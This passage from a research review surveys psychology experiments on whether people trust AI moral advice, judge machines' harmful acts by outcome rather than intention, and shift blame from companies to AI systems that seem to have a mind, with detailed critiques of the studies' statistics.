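- People who saw both without labels chose the AI's in 53.7% of cases.

The labels lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points. This is good evidence that knowing the source matters, since the advice was identical and only the labels differed. The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret because the question changed too. The first group said whom they would rather get advice from, while the second said which advice was more useful, and a person can find a chatbot's advice useful but still prefer to ask a human. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase may come from the wording.

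The researchers did not measure how much agency or experience people attributed to the AI. People may have rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI because the AI seemed to lack a mind, but they may also have doubted its accuracy or deferred to a human expert's reputation.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) ran experiments in which 153 people judged answers from humans and older GPT-3.5 models without being told the source, and guessed which were which. Participants agreed less with answers they thought came from an AI, regardless of the actual source. But in the most distressing dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with the humans'.

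This may reflect prejudice against machines, or people who disliked an answer may have concluded that a machine wrote it. Garcia and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they didn't randomly assign people's beliefs about the source of each answer. They also didn't measure perceived agency or experience, so they can't say whether a lack of either made the supposed AI answers less acceptable.

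### Trusting an artificial moral advisor

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system intended to help people make ethical decisions. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies, with a total of 2,604 UK adults, that tested how much people trust such advisors. Myers and Everett preregistered the studies, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

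The first two studies, with 1,008 and 1,030 people, used dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding and killing everyone hiding in a cellar. Participants read advice from either human experts or AI advisors. Some of the advice was utilitarian, meaning it aimed for the best overall consequences, and some appealed to a duty, such as the duty not to kill. Participants rated how trustworthy the advisor was on a scale from 1 to 7.

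Participants in Myers and Everett's study trusted an AI advisor less than a human one, even when both gave the same advice. They were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice than for following a human's. The gap in trust remained when Myers and Everett took into account whether participants agreed with the advice. Agreeing with an advisor once also did less to make participants expect to agree again if the advisor was an AI, so they seem to have treated good advice from an AI as more of a fluke.

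One possible reason is that people expect an AI to have different moral principles from theirs. In the second study, participants were more surprised when the AI gave non-utilitarian advice, and when the human gave utilitarian advice. The last study tested this expectation without labels. Its 377 participants read about a man who can stop a bomb from killing five colleagues only by killing another one. In one variation a woman faced the choice, and in another there were about 1,000 people to save. Four advisors judged all three versions:

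- One always recommended the killing.
- One never did.
- One recommended it only when it would save 1,000 people.
- One recommended it only when the person facing the choice was a woman.

Participants then learned that at least one advisor was an AI. Nearly half (48.5%) picked the advisor that always recommended killing as the most likely to be an AI, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The advisor that never recommended killing was the most common choice for the human (38.2%) and the most trusted. In a similar study with 189 people, which had no consistently utilitarian advisor, participants thought the advisor swayed by an irrelevant detail was the most likely to be an AI. People may therefore expect an AI to be either coldly calculating or erratic, depending on which advisors they are shown.

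The expectation that AI will be utilitarian can't fully explain the distrust, because people also trusted the AI less when it gave non-utilitarian advice. In the second study, once agreement was taken into account, recommending that someone be sacrificed reduced trust in the human advisor more than trust in the AI. Perhaps people judged the AI less harshly because they already expected such advice from it. That expectation may also be wrong, since Garcia and colleagues found that the two GPT-3.5 models they tested were no more utilitarian than their human participants, and that the newer one was less so in dilemmas like the one on the bridge.

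Myers and Everett didn't measure perceived agency or experience. A utilitarian advisor may seem unable to feel, which would connect their results to perceived experience, but they didn't test this.

If people worry about an AI's principles, they should worry less when humans have already chosen those principles. Nyilasy and colleagues' clothing-company experiment fits this idea. People favoured the human over the AI more strongly for setting labour standards than for applying them, and their reasons in the case of setting standards had more to do with human judgment and less with ulterior motives. Someone who sets standards has to work out what workers are owed, while someone who applies them mainly has to resist temptation.

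Nyilasy and colleagues describe the AI's advantage as procedural. It can apply the rule against forced labour to every supplier in the same way and keep a record, but it doesn't decide whether forced labour is wrong. By the same reasoning, an employee might ask a chatbot whether an expense claim breaks the company's rules, but not whether to report a friend who broke them. This explanation relies on the reasons people wrote down, not on ratings of agency or experience. People can also invent reasons for a preference they already have, so the comparison can't show that perceived mind caused that preference.

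### What makes an AI seem moral

Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, asked 758 people to read moral dilemmas relevant to young adults and imagine asking a chatbot for advice. Respondents who saw more agency in the chatbot also saw it as more moral. Those who found it more humanlike or more alive also rated it as more moral, and their higher ratings of its agency statistically accounted for this link. Perceived likeability and intelligence were linked to perceived morality but not to perceived agency.

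On this evidence, a chatbot may seem moral to some people because they think it has intentions of its own, and to others just because they find it pleasant and clever. But Liew and colleagues measured everything in a single survey, so people who already thought chatbots were moral may have rated them higher on every measure. Their definition of agency also includes acting independently, which is closer to autonomy. They left out experience because people usually see little of it in chatbots, and they measured how moral the chatbot seemed, not whether anyone would take its advice.

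Experiments can test causation more directly by changing how intelligent an AI seems. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports three pilot studies that did this. In the first, participants read either that experts expect AI to surpass human intelligence or that they expect it never to match it. The second described OmegaAI, a fictional system that either impressed vaccine researchers or gave them nonsense. In the third, OmegaAI began as roughly equal to ChatGPT and then became "super intelligent". Participants rated how moral the AI was, or would become, from 1 to 7. They also compared its morality with a human's, from −3 (much less moral) to 3 (much more moral).

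| Pilot study | People | Morality, less intelligent AI | Morality, more intelligent AI | Compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the near future | 331 | 2.57 | 3.20 | −1.65, rising to −1.16 |
| OmegaAI and vaccines | 374 | 2.72 | 3.65 | −1.60, rising to −0.76 |
| OmegaAI before and after its leap | 185 | 3.22 | 3.46 | −1.00, rising to −0.77 |

Greater intelligence made the AI seem more moral in each study, but never as moral as a human. The effect was smallest in the third study, which had the most dramatic description of the AI. When other participants in that study read that OmegaAI had instead made a leap in morality, its morality rating rose from 3.18 to 5.08. People evidently don't assume that a highly intelligent machine will also be moral.

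In the first two studies, people trusted the more intelligent AI more (3.80 compared with 3.26 in the first, and 4.63 compared with 3.10 in the second). In the first study, they also saw it as more dangerous (5.08 compared with 4.05). The large difference in trust in the second study may be partly because, in the other version of the story, OmegaAI's developers had made claims that turned out to be false. Intelligence here meant reasoning, solving problems and gaining knowledge, which overlaps with agency but leaves out self-control. The pilots didn't measure experience or give anyone moral advice, so they show that a machine can seem more moral when it seems to think well, but not that people are more likely to follow its advice.

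### Changing one's own judgment

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had ChatGPT argue against people's moral judgments. Fifty-six people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 judged whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. After each judgment, they read a counterargument and judged again.

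In the first dilemma, 32% of people changed sides, and in the second, 37% did. Older people changed their ratings more in the first dilemma. In the second, older people who did worse on cognitive tests were more likely to move towards ChatGPT's position. People who felt unsure or found the decision difficult were also easier to sway, but general trust in AI made no detectable difference.

Tamura and colleagues didn't include a group that reconsidered without a counterargument, or one that read a counterargument from a human. Some people might have changed sides just because they had to answer twice. The study also didn't examine perceived agency or experience, so its results can't show that people changed sides because ChatGPT seemed to have a mind. The results do suggest that a person's own uncertainty matters more than their general opinion of AI.

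*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI's influence with pressure from a group. The experiment adapted Solomon Asch's classic studies, in which people went along with a majority that was plainly wrong. In the new version, 165 people in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas. Some answered on a video call with six actors who all gave the same answers, four of them before the participant's turn. Others heard a robotic voice they believed was an independent AI, although an assistant was playing recordings. The voice either gave only its answers or added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave answers that most people would reject.

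On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the group with the human majority scored 1.12, the group with the AI that gave reasons scored 1.23, and the group with the AI that only gave answers scored 1.56. One AI that gave reasons seems to have influenced participants almost as much as a unanimous group of people.

However, the paper's description of the index is puzzling. Venerina and colleagues counted closeness to a control group's answers as conformity, yet they had written the script to oppose those answers. They may have meant closeness to the scripted answers. If the description is correct, a low score would mean resistance and the order would be reversed. They also suggest that giving reasons could make an AI seem more like a human thinker, which would give perceived mind a role, but they can't test this because they recorded participants' moods and mental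 effort, not how much agency or experience participants saw in the AI.

### Do good arguments persuade, whoever makes them?

A simple explanation for all this would be that people respond to arguments. A good reason not to lend the money is as good from a program with no mind as it is from a friend. If this explanation is right, the same advice should be equally persuasive from a human and an AI, and advice with good reasons should persuade more than advice without them. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested both predictions.

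In the first study, 189 UK adults read everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who would pay $300. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy. On a 100-point scale, answers were about 13 points closer to the selfish option after selfish advice than after generous advice. The stated source made no detectable difference to this effect, although participants rated the human as more reliable than the AI (57.6 versus 51.1).

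Landes and colleagues measured neither agency nor experience, but a philosopher presumably seems to have far more of both than ChatGPT does. If people needed to see a mind behind advice before following it, the human label should have made them more likely to follow it. The study was too small to rule out such an effect. Calculated from the published statistics, the margin of error on the difference between the labels is about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself. Landes and colleagues also cite two studies by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, from 2023 and 2026, in which people followed moral advice in sacrificial dilemmas whether it came from a human or ChatGPT. Those results make it less likely that Landes and colleagues missed a large difference.

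A second study, with 490 people, varied how useful the AI's earlier advice was. Participants put their own questions to "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma that participants had already judged. People with the useless version trusted it less and were less willing to follow its advice in future, but they revised their judgments of the dilemma about as much as everyone else.

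The third study, with 663 people, is evidence against the idea that an AI's arguments are what persuade people, although the earlier results fit it. The AI recommended the selfish option and gave ordinary reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. Without reasons, the recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. With ordinary reasons, the shift was about 10 points, judging from the published averages, and the difference could be due to chance. Absurd reasons moved people 7 points the other way.

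Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI's recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. Krügel's 2026 study also found that adding a justification didn't make advice more persuasive. But the third study may have underestimated how persuasive good reasons can be. It used only selfish advice, and people in the first study had rated the quality of such advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the generous advice. The version meant to omit reasons also partly gave them, because it repeated the facts of the case and ended with the $300 offer.

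If their index means what they intended, Venerina and colleagues found that giving reasons helped. But their AI gave either a bare answer or an answer with an explanation, so the messages with reasons were also longer. People may take a longer answer as a sign of more thought, even if they don't find the reasons convincing. Landes and colleagues avoided this problem by making all their messages about the same length.

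The evidence therefore only half supports the argument explanation, because people can change their moral judgments without seeing much of a mind in the advisor, but good arguments don't seem to be the main cause. To test perceived mind directly, researchers still need to give everyone the same advice from the same AI and vary only how capable of thinking or feeling it seems. The evidence so far suggests that people may follow moral advice from an AI they say they don't trust, which is different from granting it authority.

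## Does a machine's apparent mind change how wrong its actions seem?

Before a machine acts, people can judge whether it should be making the decision. Afterward, they can also judge how wrong the act was. If a grocery van swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian, people tend to find this worse when a computer was driving than when a person was. But if a university's admissions process is biased against minority applicants, people tend to find it worse when a person made the decisions.

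People may give more weight to outcomes when they judge machines and to intentions when they judge humans, which could explain both cases. If they do this because machines seem to have less of a mind, they should judge a machine more as they would a human when it seems better able to think or feel.

### How harm and intention combine

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) provide the broadest evidence for this pattern in *How Humans Judge Machines*. They gave 5,904 people in the United States dozens of scenarios, each in human and machine versions that were otherwise the same. About 150 to 200 people read each version, and in most scenarios they rated how wrong, harmful and intentional the act was. The work predates ChatGPT, and the machines were fictional algorithms, robots and self-driving cars.

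In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town, and the decision-maker can save half the people for certain or try to save everyone, with a 50% chance of failure. The decision-maker chooses to try to save everyone. When the attempt failed, participants on average judged the human's choice as slightly right and the machine's as slightly wrong. In the car accidents, they saw the machine's action as more intentional than the driver's, although they usually attributed more intention to humans. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see an accident as bad luck when a person is involved and as an error when a machine is.

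People may also worry more about a machine's error because they expect other machines to share the fault. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports two experiments on immoral acts by a chatbot or a human assistant. In the first, with 720 people, the act lowered opinions of all chatbots about as much as it lowered opinions of all human assistants. In the second, this spillover persisted for the AI but not the human. Someone who thinks every copy of a driving program shares a flaw has a reason to focus on the injury it causes, whatever kind of mind the program seems to have.

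Hidalgo and colleagues summarised their results with equations that predict an act's wrongness (W) from its perceived harm (H) and intention (I), all on scales from 0 to 1. Leaving out the constant that sets the starting level, the equations are:

- for machines, W = 0.345H − 0.168I + 0.303HI
- for humans, W = 0.182H − 0.163I + 0.513HI

The last term multiplies harm by intention, so harm can count for more when it seems deliberate. In an accident, where I is 0, harm has nearly twice as much weight for a machine as for a human. For a severe harm (H = 0.8), a change from wholly accidental to wholly deliberate adds about 0.25 to the wrongness of a human's act but only 0.07 to a machine's.

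Hidalgo and colleagues sum up their book by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, though they acknowledge that this is a simplification. Harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in how wrong actions seemed, for both humans and machines, while intention alone explained 2% at most. Intention explained so little partly because the scenarios included good deeds, which seem better when they are deliberate. Outcomes matter a great deal in judgments of humans too, and the main difference between humans and machines is how much intention changes the weight people give to outcomes.

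Hidalgo and colleagues also admit to a "heroic assumption" in their equations, which treat harm and intention as fixed inputs even though people's ratings of both depend on whether a human or a machine acted. The equations therefore describe how the ratings are related, but people may not reach their verdicts by combining harm and intention in this way.

### Sacrificing one person to save four

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) had earlier reported consistent results. In two online experiments, a total of 316 people read about a repairman or an advanced repair robot in a coal mine. A train with no brakes is about to kill four miners, and the only way to save them is to switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. People expected the robot to switch the train more than they expected the human to, and blamed the robot more than the human if it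 didn't. They blamed the human more for switching the train than for doing nothing, even though they generally thought he was permitted to switch it.

People seem to be judging the robot by the number of survivors. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found a similar tendency in Japan and the United States to blame robots more for failing to intervene. But the effect does not always appear. An appendix to *How Humans Judge Machines* describes a repeat of the coal-mine experiment in which 711 people each judged both the repairman and the robot. When the lone miner was a stranger, people blamed both more for switching the train than for doing nothing, and the pattern did not differ reliably between human and robot.

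People judged the repairman and the robot differently when the lone miner was the repairman's father or the engineer who built the robot. On a scale from 0 to 100, the repairman's blame averaged 52 for sacrificing his father and 30 for letting the four others die. The robot's averages were 38 and 32. People may expect a son to love his father but not a robot to love its engineer, in which case perceived experience would affect blame. The experiment didn't measure perceived mind, though, and people may instead think that sons have duties that robots lack.

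People do not always want a machine to save the most lives. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 people in total, on a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably when it saved one innocent victim than when it saved two people who had caused the accident. The double standard between humans and machines may disappear when a norm is clear. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports experiments in which people blamed agents more for violating a norm, and the increase was about the same for humans and machines.

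### Giving a machine more agency

In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) varied a machine's apparent mind to see whether judgments of wrongness changed. They had 625 UK participants after excluding people who failed an attention check or gave the same answer to every question. They first released the work in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

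Participants read a description of Alice, who was a human for 118 of them and one of four machines for the other 507. The machine descriptions combined high or low agency with high or low experience. After rating Alice's mind, everyone judged the same nine acts, eight of them from Hidalgo and colleagues' book. The acts included the swerving van, the failed tsunami rescue, biased university admissions and an excavator that digs through an unmarked grave.

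Zhang and colleagues then fitted equations like those in the book. The equations they settled on don't include experience, because its estimated effects were inconsistent. Agency made a clear difference:

- low-agency machine: W = 0.38H + 0.222I + 0.198
- high-agency machine: W = 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI + 0.198
- human: W = 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI + 0.161

The number at the end of each equation is the predicted wrongness of a harmless act that nobody intended. A severe accident might have harm at 0.8 and intention at 0.1. For the low-agency machine, its predicted wrongness is 0.38 × 0.8 + 0.222 × 0.1 + 0.198, or about 0.52. For the high-agency machine, the weight of harm is much lower, and the term that multiplies harm by intention adds only 0.310 × 0.8 × 0.1, so the total is about 0.42. For a human who did the same thing, it is about 0.38. The second row below shows the same calculation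 for an equally severe harm that seems deliberate.

| Act | Low-agency machine | High-agency machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe accident (H = 0.8, I = 0.1) | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Severe deliberate harm (H = 0.8, I = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

According to these equations, apparent agency makes a machine's accident seem less wrong and its deliberate harm seem more wrong. Both effects bring judgments of the machine closer to judgments of a human.

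Zhang and colleagues also used their equations to calculate the average gap in predicted wrongness between the human and each machine, across all combinations of harm and intention. The gap was 0.0675 for the low-agency machine and 0.0298 for the high-agency one, so higher agency more than halved an already small gap. This average counts every combination equally, although participants rarely saw the acts as highly intentional (the median rating was 0.2). Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error for either gap.

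### How secure is the result for agency?

The result for accidents is better supported than the one for deliberate harm. Zhang and colleagues fitted the model first as an ordinary regression and then in a version that allows for some participants being harsher judges in general. They kept only the terms that were statistically significant in both versions and did not refit the model. One dropped term, which was significant in the second version, reduces the weight of intention for high-agency machines.

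For a machine with low experience, restoring the dropped terms to the ordinary regression barely changes the predictions for a severe accident, which are now 0.53 for wrongness with low agency and 0.41 with high agency. But the predictions for deliberate harm become 0.75 and 0.74, so agency no longer makes it seem worse. In the second version of the model, harm also has less weight for high-agency machines when intention is low. At the median level of harm, however, intention has less weight for these machines too, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues concluded. Their experiment therefore supports the idea that apparent agency makes people focus less on harm when they judge a machine's accidents, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that apparent agency makes people pay more attention to the machine's intentions.

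The equations also compare acts that people rated as equally harmful and equally intentional. Describing Alice as able to plan might lead people to see an accident as more intentional, but the equations would not count that as an effect of agency. Agency's full effect on how wrong an act seems could therefore be larger or smaller than the worked example suggests.

All the machines also had the same human name, Alice. In the German experiments described earlier, a human name made judgments of a self-driving car milder, so the name could help explain why Zhang and colleagues found smaller differences than those in the book. A nameless machine with little apparent agency might be judged more harshly for its accidents.

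### Does it matter whether a machine seems to feel?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people judge machines more like humans when they see more agency in them, but not when they see more experience. The second half of this conclusion is stronger than their results allow. Three terms in the model describe how experience changes the weight of harm, of intention and of the two combined, and all three change sign between the two versions:

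| Term | Ordinary regression | Allowing for harsher and milder judges |
|---|---|---|
| Experience × harm | 0.089 | −0.127 |
| Experience × intention | 0.174 | −0.215 |
| Experience × harm × intention | −0.170 | 0.314 |

In the severe accident, the terms for experience together add about 0.08 to wrongness in the first version and subtract about 0.10 in the second, leaving aside each participant's general harshness. The terms for agency subtract 0.12 and 0.22. To show that experience makes no difference, Zhang and colleagues would have needed estimates close to zero with narrow margins of error. Their estimates are fairly large and point in opposite directions, so experience might make a machine's accident seem more wrong, less wrong or neither.

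The questions Zhang and colleagues used to check the descriptions also covered only part of experience. The experience score averaged ratings of Alice's capacity to be afraid, to be aware of things and to have a personality. Awareness overlaps with consciousness, which Malle found to belong almost equally to experience and agency. None of the three questions was about guilt or remorse, yet Zhang and colleagues suggest that guilt, regret and remorse might affect moral judgment even if experience as a whole does not. A driver who is horrified by the accident may seem less callous than one who feels nothing, and the same could be true of a machine.

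### Robots that look human

A more human appearance can also make a machine seem to have more of a mind. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016) reused the coal mine dilemma with drawings of four decision-makers: a stationary AI, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot and a man. The text for the two robots was identical. In the first experiment, with 633 people, neutral wording produced the expected difference in blame, rated from none to the most possible. The mechanical robot averaged 31.4 for doing nothing and 24.0 for switching the train, while the man averaged 27.8 and 47.9. People blamed the humanoid robot about 10 points more for switching than for doing nothing, so its pattern resembled the man's.

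But the evidence that appearance made the difference is weak. The comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). A second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce the result, and participants blamed even the mechanical robot more for acting than for doing nothing. In a third, with 423 people, participants again blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for doing nothing, but the difference between its pattern of blame and the man's narrowly missed significance.

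People also blamed the stationary AI in much the same pattern as the man, although it looked nothing like a man. Malle and Scheutz suspect that participants had no clear idea what an AI was, so they relied on their usual sense of right and wrong. That may be less true now that so many people have used chatbots.

These differences were in blame. None of the three experiments found a reliable difference of this kind in wrongness. Participants were reluctant to call either choice wrong, perhaps because there are good reasons for both. They were also more willing to apply the idea of wrongness to machines than the idea of blame. In the first experiment, about 17% rejected the idea that an artificial agent's act could be morally wrong, while 36% rejected the idea of blaming one.

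Malle and Scheutz measured perceived mind in their third experiment. Participants rated robots very low on experience (1.61) and moderately on agency (3.55), and which drawing they saw made no difference. But the questions were about robots in general, so participants could have seen more of a mind in the humanoid robot without changing their answers.

Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, avoided this problem by asking 624 people to rate the mind of the particular robot or human they saw. The "uncanny valley" is the idea that robots that look almost human make people uneasy. Participants saw a photograph of one of four real robots or a human, then rated how moral that agent's choices seemed in five dilemmas, including whether to push someone off a footbridge to save others. Such ratings are closer to judgments of wrongness than blame is.

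People judged the choice to sacrifice someone as less moral when either of two creepy robots made it than when the human or a more pleasant-looking robot did. When the agent refused to sacrifice anyone, people judged the creepy robots more favorably. One of the two looked very mechanical. The other was the most humanlike and the creepiest of the robots, and its mind ratings were close to the human's. Yet its choices did not receive the most humanlike judgments, which suggests that seeing more of a mind in a robot is not enough to make people judge it like a human.

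Adjusting for perceived mind left the pattern almost unchanged. Adjusting for creepiness weakened the pattern for sacrifices enough that it could be due to chance, but didn't do so for refusals. Laakasuo concluded that perceived mind doesn't drive the effect. But the test can't separate agency from experience, because Laakasuo averaged all 17 questions about mind into a single score. The effects were modest, and the one for refusals was unexpected. In a second study, 221 visitors to a Finnish library saw computer-generated faces, and appearance made no detectable difference.

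People judged Laakasuo's robots more harshly for sacrificing someone, but in the coal mine dilemma they wanted the robot to make the sacrifice. Laakasuo thinks the difference comes from the dilemmas, because pushing a person to his death is more direct than switching a train. The results also conflict with those of *Moral Uncanny Valley* (2021), which used similar dilemmas but showed only faces. According to Laakasuo, people there judged the more humanlike robots' choices as less moral whether or not the robots sacrificed someone. A human appearance therefore has no consistent effect on how wrong a robot's actions seem, and it can make people uneasy as well as lead them to see more of a mind in the robot.

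### When the action changes the apparent mind

*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025) showed that a driver's choice affects how much moral agency people see in that driver. The size of the effect can depend on whose life is at stake. In the second experiment, with 269 people, a car has to hit two pedestrians or go off a cliff and kill the person inside. On a five-point scale, a human driver's moral agency averaged 4.34 if he sacrificed himself and 2.68 if he saved himself. The AI's averaged 3.30 if it sacrificed the human driver and 2.80 if it saved him.

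The choice made a much larger difference for the human, perhaps because going off the cliff meant giving up his own life, while the AI would be giving up someone else's. Participants' emotions fit this explanation. They felt more contempt, anger and disgust towards the AI than towards the human when the driver died, but more contempt and anger towards the human when the pedestrians died.

These emotions are only a rough guide to wrongness, which the experiments didn't measure directly. But the emotions suggest that people can judge a human and a machine differently for causing the same deaths, because their situations differ. An equation based on harm and intention would leave this difference out, because it has no term for whose life is at stake. In the first experiment, with 254 people, all the potential victims were pedestrians, and the choice affected perceived moral agency about equally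 for the human and the AI.

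## Is an AI that seems to have a mind blamed more, and its makers less?

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center's priority list for COVID-19 vaccines included some administrators and remote workers but left off nearly all of its resident physicians, who were treating patients on the front line. Only 7 of more than 1,300 residents received doses. Joo (2024) recounts in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that the centre's leaders attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms", and that some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks".

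Leaders who choose and run an algorithm are better off if people blame it instead of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of humanlike AI, warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". This worry assumes that people will blame an AI more if it seems to have a mind, and that they will then blame its makers less. Experiments support the first prediction fairly well, but support for the second comes mostly from studies that made people divide a fixed amount of blame.

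### Blame for a robot that means to do harm

The early evidence was correlational. *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used seven events that the media had reported as moral failures by AI, such as a beauty contest in which an AI judge picked mostly light-skinned winners. When the account included a violation, people attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, the programmer or the users. People who saw more of a mind in the AI also attributed more wrongness and intention to it.

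This result concerns wrongness, although researchers often read it as evidence about blame. Many participants also doubted that anything immoral had happened. Even among those who read about a violation, only 43.5% were sure it was a moral one.

*Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, 2022) reports three experiments on blame with US adults. Participants read about Lucy, who maintains machines at a car-parts factory, and George, a robot that can learn, take commands and recognise faces and voices. George causes harm either by accident, because he malfunctions, or on purpose, because he has learned that he works faster without Lucy's interference. In the first experiment (276 people, including a group whose version gave no cause), he kills Lucy. In the second (186 people), he cuts her finger. In the third (151 people), he ignores her commands and costs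 the company about 20% of its quarterly profit.

Participants rated separately how far the robot, the company and the developers deserved blame, condemnation and punishment. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| What George does | Robot (accident / on purpose) | Company (accident / on purpose) | Developers (accident / on purpose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills Lucy | 2.93 / 4.35 | 5.52 / 5.33 | 5.94 / 6.13 |
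| Cuts her finger | 2.00 / 4.30 | 4.32 / 4.80 | 4.86 / 5.39 |
| Loses the company money | 2.37 / 3.57 | 3.98 / 4.57 | 4.56 / 5.46 |

People blamed the robot more when it acted on purpose, but this never reliably reduced the blame for the humans. In the two less serious cases, people also blamed the company and the developers more, perhaps because a robot that decides to hurt people seems like a worse product than one that breaks down.

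In the first two experiments, participants also saw more experience in George when he acted on purpose. The averages were 2.65 compared with 1.82 when he killed Lucy, and 2.82 compared with 1.94 when he cut her. Mediation analysis attributed part of the extra blame to this difference and none of it to agency, which is surprising because Gray and colleagues had linked punishment to agency. (For the cut finger, the article prints an effect of 0.70 with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.15, so at least one of these figures is wrong.)

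The agency scale may explain the surprising result. It covered remembering, recognising, reasoning and communicating, most of which George can do in every version of the story. It left out planning and self-control, which seem more relevant to deliberate harm. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba also acknowledge that the link with experience could be reversed, with blame leading people to perceive feeling.

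In their third experiment, participants blamed the robot 1.2 points more in the deliberate version than in the accidental one, even though its perceived agency and experience did not differ reliably between the two. People can therefore blame a machine more for acting intentionally without seeing noticeably more of a mind in it overall.

There was little sign that people blamed the makers less when they perceived more of a mind in the robot. The largest correlation between the robot's perceived mind and blame for the company or developers was −0.16, for perceived experience in the first experiment. Blame for the robot was either unrelated or positively related to blame for the company and the developers.

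### Giving the AI a name, a dog and a guitar

Joo measured perceived mind in a first study, then manipulated it in two experiments. The article appeared in December 2024, but the data come from January and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Participants judged fictional versions of systems that sort photos, rank people for vaccines or filter videos.

In Study 1, 180 people each read three of five scenarios based on real failures, including the vaccine list and a photo service that labelled African Americans as gorillas. They rated the AI's mind from 1 to 7, then divided 100% of the responsibility among four parties, so giving more to one meant giving less to another. On average, they gave the programmer 40.5%, the company 34.8%, the government 16.9% and the AI 7.8%. For each extra point of perceived mind, participants assigned the AI 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and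 the company about 3 points less. The programmer's and government's shares did not fall reliably.

Joo also separated agency from experience, but one of the published figures must be wrong. Each extra point of perceived experience went with 4.09 percentage points more responsibility for the AI, compared with 0.97 for agency. The article gives the same 4.09, with the same standard error and margin of error, for experience and the company's responsibility. That would mean people who saw more feeling in the AI also held the company more responsible, but experience and the company's responsibility have a correlation of −0.23. The AI's figure was almost certainly copied into the wrong place. The correct figure for the company is probably negative, but the article doesn't give its size.

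In Study 2, 163 people read about the vaccine list, a case of news censorship or both. Half the time, the AI had no name or personal details. The other half, it was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old male who enjoys hiking, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. This description raised the average rating of the AI's mind from 2.31 to 3.03. Participants rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7, instead of dividing 100% between them.

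In Study 3, 101 participants again divided 100% of the blame, this time after reading about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The story also described a company that planned and funded the AI, a programmer named Hana who built it, and a management team that made final decisions about videos together with the algorithm. For half the participants, the AI was Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar, has situational awareness and can make intentional decisions. Participants gave Tony an average mind rating of 2.98, compared with 2.14 for the plain AI.

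| Party | Study 2: fault from 1 to 7 (plain / humanlike AI) | Study 3: share of 100% (plain / humanlike AI) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 / 3.03 | 5.8 / 10.2 |
| Programmer | 5.78 / 6.13 | 22.5 / 25.4 |
| Company | 5.63 / 6.04 | 29.5 / 23.2 |
| Government | 5.02 / 5.23 | 11.2 / 11.1 |
| AI management team | not included | 31.0 / 30.1 |

The humanlike AI received more blame in both experiments. In Study 3, the company's share of the blame fell by 6.3 points, which Joo interprets as scapegoating. In Study 2, the company's blame rating rose. That rise could be due to chance, but its margin of error runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83, so any fall was probably trivial. This is evidence against the idea that making an AI seem humanlike protects a company from blame.

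### When blame has to add up to 100%

Joo suspects that the two experiments' results differ because they measured blame differently. The ratings from Study 2 show how this could happen. If we subtract 1 from each rating, so that "not at all" at fault counts as zero, the four parties' average fault totals 14.79 points with the plain AI and 16.43 with Tay. The company's fault rises from 4.63 to 5.04 points, but its share of the total falls from 31.3% to 30.7%. The programmer's and the government's shares fall too, although people rated both as more at fault with Tay.

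The average participant blamed everybody a little more, and the AI's blame grew fastest, though these percentages alone could suggest that Tay had taken blame away from the humans. A fixed-sum allocation can't distinguish this from a case in which people excuse the company. It's reasonable for splitting a bill, which has a fixed total, but blame has no such total. Two people who rob a bank together, for example, aren't each half as guilty as someone who robs it alone.

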